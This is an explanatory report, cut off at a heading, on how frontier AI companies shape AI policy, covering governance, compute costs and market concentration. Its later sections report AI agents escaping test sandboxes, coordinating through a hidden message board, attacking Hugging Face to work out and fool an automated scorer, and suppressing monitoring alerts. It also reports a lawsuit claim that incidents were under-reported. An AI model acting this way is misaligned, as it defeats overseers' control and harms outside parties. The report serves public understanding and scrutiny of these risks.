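# The influence of frontier AI developers on AI policy

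## Who the frontier developers are and how policy reaches them

Frontier AI developers are the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. To a large extent, the companies that build these models are also the ones that warn of catastrophe from them and the ones that governments consult when writing the rules. All three roles were visible in late September 2026. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. That same week, a leaked prospectus showed Anthropic laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Basu describes as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development,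 signed the accord and told reporters that it was only "a start."

AI policy is hard to judge because the people who know the most about the risks mostly work for companies with a great deal to gain or lose from the rules.

### Basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Models lose frontier status as more capable ones are developed. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, but newer models have long since surpassed it.

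Anderljung and Korinek (2024) write in *Frontier AI Regulation* that they and co-authors from academia, think tanks and industry introduced the term "frontier" in a July 2023 white paper. They defined a frontier model as one that is both highly capable and potentially dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The simpler definition, based on capability alone, leaves open how dangerous the models are, which is disputed. Legal definitions are narrower and vary from law to law.

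Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The most common figure in US policy is 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, while a hundred thousand such chips running constantly would take about twelve days.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, while users of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers and never hold the weights. The difference matters to regulators because a developer can monitor, patch or withdraw a closed model but cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Users can also easily remove an open model's safeguards. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's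 open models for less than $200.

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model it has not released, such as to write code or run experiments. A rule that applies only when a company releases a product does not cover it.

### The companies

As of December 2026 the group consists of five US developers and several Chinese ones.

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *built to benefit everyone*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit business, which is a public benefit corporation: a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft kept a 27% stake after the restructuring of October 2025, as reported in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed and has released some smaller ones with open weights.
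- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is also a public benefit corporation. It has traded on the Nasdaq exchange since November 19, 2026, after a record share sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It does not release Claude's weights.
- Google DeepMind is the AI division of Google, whose publicly traded parent, Alphabet, remains under the voting control of Google's two founders. Its Gemini models are closed; its smaller Gemma models are open-weight.
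- Meta, the owner of Facebook, is publicly traded, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. It made its name in AI with the open-weight Llama models, but Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that it would have to be careful about what it opened in future.
- xAI, the maker of Grok, has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since early 2026, and SpaceX itself went public that June. Lists of companies in government agreements therefore sometimes name xAI and sometimes SpaceX. It has published the weights of some older Grok models.
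- The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which grew out of its founder's hedge fund; Alibaba, a publicly traded internet company; and Moonshot AI, a start-up with venture funding. All three have published the weights of many of their most capable models.

Ordinary outside shareholders do not have final control of any of the five US companies, and the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual enough to need explaining.

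OpenAI's Foundation holds about 26% of the company's equity, but its control comes from a special share. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that this share gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the board, which it would keep even if it sold all its equity. The Foundation also has sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase the company's articles don't define. Bracy's emphasis on risk is to be expected from a member of a coalition that wants securities regulators to delay OpenAI's stock-market listing, which chief executive Sam Altman has since postponed. Part of the arrangement came out of negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained safety commitments from OpenAI using their ordinary powers over charities and corporations, without needing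 an AI law. Transformer reported that these commitments include a nonprofit veto over new model releases.

Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Two of the others carry the power, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. The other is a single share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither class pays its holders anything. In principle, a founder or a trust can take a position on regulation that lowers the share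 price, but they may not do so in practice, since all these companies still need investors' money.

Nvidia, which designs the most widely used chips for training AI models, probably appears beside the developers in government agreements for two reasons. First, chips are physical goods that few companies can make, so governments can count, license and withhold them, and this would make Nvidia a party to AI policy even if it trained no models. Second, it does train models. EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Calls for Stronger AI-Agent Safeguards at GTC Washington, D.C* (2026) describes Nvidia's chief executive calling on December 2 for continuous monitoring and adversarial testing of AI agents while promoting the company's own open model family, Nemotron 4. Nvidia's interests still differ from those of the developers that buy its chips. A safety rule that slows one developer may have little effect on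 Nvidia's sales if the others keep buying, whereas an export restriction reduces them directly.

### The instruments of policy

A federal statute, a law passed by Congress, is the strongest ordinary policy instrument in the United States. It can create duties, penalties and an agency to enforce them, and it stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. By December 2026 Congress had passed no safety statute aimed at frontier developers, which is a large part of why so much activity has relied on weaker instruments.

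One of these is the executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies. An order can impose duties on private companies only where a statute already gives the president that power. In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. Anderljung and Korinek welcomed this requirement, but thought it unclear what, if anything, the government could do if the Commerce Department learned from such a report that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The order was also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

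A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes publicly to a government and that no law enforces. Seven companies made such promises at the White House in July 2023. Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding", and its follow-up is loosely worded in places. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company that publicly breaks such a promise may still lose the goodwill of officials who buy its products, and consumer-protection law can sometimes be used against a firm that says one thing and does another. Voluntary commitments can also become the draft of a later law.

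A US state with a large enough market can in effect set rules for the whole country by passing its own statutes. California did this in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also find preemption where a company could not obey both laws at once, or where federal rules cover a field so fully that they leave no room for state law.

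A federal AI law can set a "floor," a minimum standard that lets states be stricter, or a "ceiling," which forbids them to go further. If Congress preempted state AI laws without enacting a standard of its own, there would be no rule at all. A president cannot preempt a state statute by executive order alone, so Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and put some federal funding at risk.

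In the European Union the main instrument is the regulation, a law that applies directly in every member state. The EU's AI Act covers American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. The Act states these duties broadly, so the European Commission had independent experts write a code of practice explaining how to meet them. Developers were among those consulted. Signing the code is optional, but the duties apply either way. A company that signs can cite the code as evidence of compliance, while one that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, has to satisfy the Commission some other way.

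### What influence means

A party's influence on a policy is the difference between the policy and what it would have been without the party's efforts. Influence is easy to confuse with getting the policy the party wanted.

Whether a developer likes a law doesn't show whether it influenced that law. Suppose a state legislature considers a bill that would make AI developers publish their safety test results. Company A already publishes its results, so the bill would cost it nothing and would burden its rivals. It endorses the bill and sends an executive to testify. But 70 of the 100 legislators had decided to vote yes before the executive arrived, and the bill passes with those 70 votes. The testimony changed neither the votes nor the text. Company B opposes the bill and fails to stop it, but it does persuade a committee to cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

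Nobody can observe the law that would have passed without the lobbying, so researchers have to infer it, for example by comparing drafts from before and after a meeting, or by looking at a similar jurisdiction where the company didn't lobby. These methods miss some influence, such as when a legislator expects a fight over a clause and drops it before it appears in any draft that researchers could compare.

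Industry's influence on the term "frontier AI" is hard to judge. People from industry helped write the white paper that introduced it, and within four months 28 governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of frontier AI. Industry seems to have influenced the category that regulators use, but officials who were already worried about the most powerful models might well have defined much the same category under another name.

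### Selected dates

- July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- August 1, 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- September 29, 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- July 10, 2025: The European Commission publishes the code of practice for general-purpose AI.
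- September 29, 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an order directing federal agencies to contest state AI laws.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- September 29, 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord.
- December 3, 2026: The White House announces deadlines for carrying it out.

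## Why so few companies lead in capability

AI models become more capable as developers train them with more computing power, and keeping up with the best models now costs billions of dollars a year. The leading companies can afford this because their existing models sell well. They have also begun using those models for part of their research, which may let these companies improve faster than competitors with weaker models. Outsiders can check most of this account, but the companies hold most of the evidence on whether using models for research gives them this advantage.

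### From compute to capability

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run a model through trillions of words of text and adjust its weights until it predicts well what comes next. As Caputo explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), the error in those predictions falls so regularly with added compute and data that a company can roughly forecast a model's performance before paying to train it. These regularities, called scaling laws, help explain why investors have funded such large projects.

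One well-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted this formula to several hundred training runs in 2022:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the prediction error, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. A and B are constants, and E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between a bigger model and more text. With the best division, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining error above E.

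This means leading is expensive, but also that a company with a tenth of the leader's compute may not be far behind. Prediction error is only a rough guide to usefulness, though. Caputo notes that it tracks performance on practical tasks reasonably well, but that performance is occasionally better or worse than expected.

Developers now also use a lot of compute after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. "Reasoning" models also use more compute each time they answer a question.

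### What a training run costs

Renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. This assumes that a chip rated at 10^15 operations a second sustains 4 × 10^14, because it spends much of its time idle until data arrives. The run would then take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

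Both assumptions suit Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024. Meta reported between 3.8 and 4.3 × 10^14 operations a second per chip when it trained Llama 3, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for a closely related chip when it calculated the cost of its V3 model in December 2024. Rental prices change, and at $3 an hour the bill would be about $210 million. Newer chips do more work per hour but cost more to rent.

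The largest training run with a public compute estimate is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Our World in Data, using figures from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, estimates that it used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The table uses a price of $2 per chip-hour for all three runs. The Astra row is only illustrative because OpenAI will have used newer chips on different terms.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
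|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | about 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Worked example | 10^26 | 69 million | $140 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 9.4 × 10^26 | 650 million | $1.3 billion |

Total spending explains why there are so few frontier developers better than the price of one training run does, since many large companies could afford $140 million. According to Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure from July to September 2026 alone. At that rate, it spends $140 million in about a day and a quarter, and the cost of an Astra-sized run in twelve days. Compute budgets also have to cover experiments, runs that never become products and answering customers' requests, and salaries are a further expense.

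A newcomer with enough money for a single frontier run would therefore still lack the experiments that show what to train and how. It would also need more compute each year to catch up. Our World in Data reports that the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If the largest runs grew at that rate, matching the largest one a year after Astra would cost about $5.6 billion at the same chip prices.

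### Who can pay for the next round

The leaders' revenue has grown about as fast as their costs. You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) measures revenue by run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

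Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending comes to almost $40 billion a year on the same basis, so its customers may now be paying for all of its compute, though not necessarily for staff and other expenses. A new competitor would have to raise nearly all of that money from investors until it had a model worth buying. The leaders can raise money from investors too, and the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised when it went public would cover about two years of compute at the third-quarter rate. However, its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

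The ranking within the group is much less stable than the group's membership. Anthropic, whose run rate was only $1 billion at the start of 2025, has since overtaken OpenAI. You and Bye warn that some of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with OpenAI, so they also add the two companies' run rates together. The total rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

### How concentrated the field is

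Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the most, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's share runs on chips it designed itself. These estimates don't identify the owners of a significant minority of chips.

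OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on large cloud companies for their compute. A new competitor would probably have to rent from the same few suppliers, some of which have a stake in which developers succeed. Google trains its own frontier models, and Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI.

Frontier developers still don't use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that a lot of it went elsewhere, although OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the world as a whole. So there are enough chips for another frontier developer, but it would have to outbid their current users.

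Compute is split even more unevenly by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that about 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares are based on where the chips are, but Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, so 10% probably understates the compute they can use.

Counts of models also suggest that few companies lead, but the data have large gaps. Companies, rather than universities or governments, produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. According to Our World in Data, the seven models with the highest compute estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. But about half of the notable models in Epoch's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute estimate. Anthropic may be missing from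 the top seven only because nobody has a good estimate for its models.

Capability is less concentrated than spending. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In early 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind. Even so, they are capable. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which one of them, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

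Measuring the lag in months can hide a change in the capability gap. If the leaders start to improve twice as fast and their followers stay seven months behind, the difference in capability doubles.

### AI that speeds up AI research

There is some evidence that the leaders have indeed sped up, and that their own models are a large part of the reason.

OpenAI has published two reports on this. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), estimated that by mid-August the company's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. An agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. The median researcher was using a little over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

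By October the median was $2,400 a day per researcher, or about $600,000 a year, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarizes the second report, from November. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but a university would not. In a survey of 101 people for the same report, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that compute can now replace some skilled labor, which helps whoever has the most compute.

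OpenAI also estimated how often its agents finished delegated tasks without anyone stepping in. The share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers changed what they delegated over the same months, so part of the gain may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, avoids that problem by giving models a fixed set of tasks instead. It measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

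METR's trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), every alternative analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons are also a poor guide to work inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and 41 times as long as Google's.

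The difference may exist partly because a computer can check the answers to METR's main tasks, which isn't true of much research. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's researchers likewise complained about their agents' judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

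METR spent eleven weeks examining whether better models were arriving sooner at Anthropic, which time horizons and completed tasks don't show. It had access to internal data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. The 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models.

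It is harder to say how much this helps the leaders stay ahead, because none of these studies measures whether AI widens the gap between developers. If every company could use the same agents at the same price, they might all speed up together. But the leaders have some advantages they don't share, including unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the speed-up at Anthropic is clear only when the data includes those models. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The leaders also have the compute to run thousands of agents and test their proposals, and OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

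Knowing how to organize such research is valuable too. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could learn a good deal from its methods.

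### Whether the lead will last

Falling training costs are the most familiar reason to expect more competition. They make any given level of capability available to more companies, which is probably why followers tend to be months behind instead of years, but they don't make it cheap to reach that level first. DeepSeek V3 performed close to the leading models of its time for a reported $5.6 million, but DeepSeek said that this figure covered only the final run and left out earlier research and experiments. More importantly, the leaders can copy an efficient method, especially a published one, and apply it to a run a hundred times larger.

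Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, also helps followers. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model, to train much smaller models, one of which beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. A follower can do the same with a competitor's model if it can collect enough answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese company of doing this to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. But outsiders can't distill a model that hasn't been released, so a leader that keeps its best model private for six months can use it for research during that time without rivals distilling it.

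A change in how developers train models could in principle undo the advantages of scale. Caputo argued in early 2025 that pretraining might be reaching its limits, because the world's stock of text is finite and several companies were reportedly disappointed by their latest large training runs. He expected that if progress came from other methods, many more companies would produce frontier models, which would also weaken laws that use training compute as a threshold. Developers have since turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning, but few other companies have joined the leaders. The newer methods also need a great deal of compute, and the leaders' spending on it has grown faster than before. Caputo's argument would apply better to a method that gained little from extra compute, but no leading developer appears to rely on one.

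The supply of chips may be a bigger obstacle for the leaders. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on compute has grown three- or fourfold a year, which they can sustain only by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI expects that the top developers could hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on how fast the total supply grows. That could give followers time to catch up or leave them with very few chips.

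US export policy works against the Chinese followers in particular. They had been getting around limits on chip imports by renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. The effect will depend on how many licenses the department grants and how quickly Chinese chipmakers can fill the gap. If the rule slows Chinese developers, the US companies will lose some of their closest competitors, including the makers of the best open-weight models.

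## Why safety concern centres on the same companies

Most people who worry about catastrophic AI risk want governments to watch the companies that lead in capability. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The gravest AI risks come from the most capable systems.
2. Those systems exist first inside a few companies, often before release.
3. Only those companies can change the systems at the source, by retraining them, restricting them or shutting them down.
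4. So scrutiny should center on those companies.

The evidence for the first three steps is much better than it was a year ago, mostly because of two episodes in 2026 in which AI models proved very good at hacking. But the argument covers only the gravest risks, and a lot of the harm that people now blame on AI comes from ordinary products.

### Capability and danger

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided against a public release. It found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that people had missed for 27 years. In Anthropic's test of turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic said it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and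 that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, any company that builds a more capable general-purpose model should expect it to be better at hacking too.

Those are a company's figures about its own product. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, separately tested Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

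Capability is only part of what makes a system dangerous, however. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from banking regulation to propose a rough measure of how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the compute behind the model, used as a proxy for its capability. A and R are both scored from 0 to 1. A is how freely the model can act compared with the most autonomous system in the industry, and R is how many users and other systems it can affect compared with the most widely used model.

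A new model still in an isolated test, with a C of 10^27, an A of 0.9 and an R of 0.001, would score 9 × 10^23. An older chatbot with a tenth of the compute, an A of 0.3 and an R of 1 would score 3 × 10^25, about 33 times as much. But if the new model got out of its test and its R rose to 0.1, its score would rise to 9 × 10^25, three times the chatbot's. Mehta would therefore never let R fall to zero for a highly capable model, however well its developer has isolated it.

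The formula is crude and nobody has calibrated it, but it shows why the first step is more convincing as a claim about the worst outcomes than about total harm. In an ordinary year, a weaker model that a billion people use can easily do more damage than a stronger one.

Butterick (2026) complains in *Big AI to humanity* that science-fiction scenarios about the worst outcomes mainly express fear and don't point to realistic changes in policy. He represents the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies, so he has his own reasons for wanting attention elsewhere. But he accepts one part of the usual scenario, that AI systems hack their way out of a container, because it has already happened.

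### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be cut off from the internet and from each other. It switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could really do.

Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents given one often looked for a way to cheat, and in the process discovered they could leave each other messages through shared software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. A single agent handed out many of the assignments.

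The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and fail any agent that had obtained an answer the wrong way. Most joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets. According to OpenAI's report, they also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

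The episode supports the second step of the argument especially well, because the model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, estimated that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognized the attack as unsafe. If so, the riskiest version of a model can be the one inside the company, where customers never see it and laws about product releases don't apply. Mehta counts such internal systems among the least governed.

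METR's account is the best outside evidence on the episode, but it has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI's safeguards and its response were outside their remit. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also says that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

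Companies besides OpenAI also have this problem. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic has disclosed cases in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

### How long the companies are alone with a capability

The companies that develop a capability first don't keep their lead for long. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, mostly software and security companies, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Within a month, the AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same simulated network, and the model completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public. Open-weight models are only months behind.

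This is a serious objection to monitoring only the leading companies. Once anyone can download a model with a given capability, inspecting the company that had it first does nothing to contain it. A government that monitored only five American companies would miss most of the people who could misuse a capable model a year later.

The best argument for watching the leading companies is that defenders can use the months before a capability spreads to prepare. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Software companies needed time to fix them, and they could start early only because Anthropic told them. Watching the leaders is therefore useful mainly for warning everyone else, and at present those warnings depend largely on the AI developers' goodwill.

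### Who can change a model

After the break-in, Hugging Face could repair its servers and cancel stolen credentials, but only OpenAI could retrain the prototype, stop its own tests or disclose which safeguards it had switched off, which is the claim in the third step.

Being the only one who can fix a problem doesn't mean that a company will fix it. OpenAI's own chronology shows how many chances it had:

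- In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes, and some got onto the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the shared software. They took it offline and made changes over two days.
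- On July 7, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. By the next day agents had found a new way to pass messages.
- On July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI detected suspicious activity. It made the connection to the attack on July 20.

OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't realize at the time how significant the message board was. An outside inspector might also have missed its significance, but would have had less reason to keep the tests on schedule.

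More recent disclosures suggest that this kind of oversight is getting harder. OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The third step still holds if developers struggle to control their own models, but it is less reassuring.

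Open-weight models are the main exception to the third step, because their developers can't recall them after release. This is a reason to examine such models before release, while one company still controls them.

Scrutinizing companies one at a time can also miss risks they share. Mehta points out that a trick for getting past one company's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any one company has finished its own review. He compares this with banking before 2008, when regulators examined individual banks but paid too little attention to risks that had built up across all of them. Regulators who focus on frontier developers would therefore need to compare their findings across companies.

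### Two lawsuits

Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in November 2026 make versions of this argument. Both rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices of any kind, rather than on a law written for AI. The allegations in both are unproven.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company on November 16. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable," arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and gave investigators little more than public material and redacted messages. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity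 failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

Bonta scorns talk of "rogue" AI and treats the case as corporate negligence, much like that of a chemical company that stored something dangerous in a leaky tank. One can therefore accept steps two to four of the argument without believing anything exotic about AI.

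The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and to remove what it calls a public nuisance, meaning a threat to rights that the whole community shares. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once for each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of people misled, could produce a far larger sum. Even so, an order that changed how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more.

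OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The first point is a fair complaint about being the only defendant, but it is a weak defense of the industry because it implies that the other leading developers need the same scrutiny.

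Four nonprofits had already filed a broader lawsuit on November 12: the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems, and that further development could lead to a permanent loss of human control. As evidence, they cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

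To sue under this law, private plaintiffs have to show that the conduct cost them money or property. The nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement.

The order would be harder to win. The nonprofits go well beyond the four-step argument because they want the leading companies to stop altogether, not just accept closer supervision. A court would have to decide that no safer way of developing new models would be enough. It would also have to consider that developers it hadn't named, including Chinese ones, would continue.

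### Harm from ordinary products

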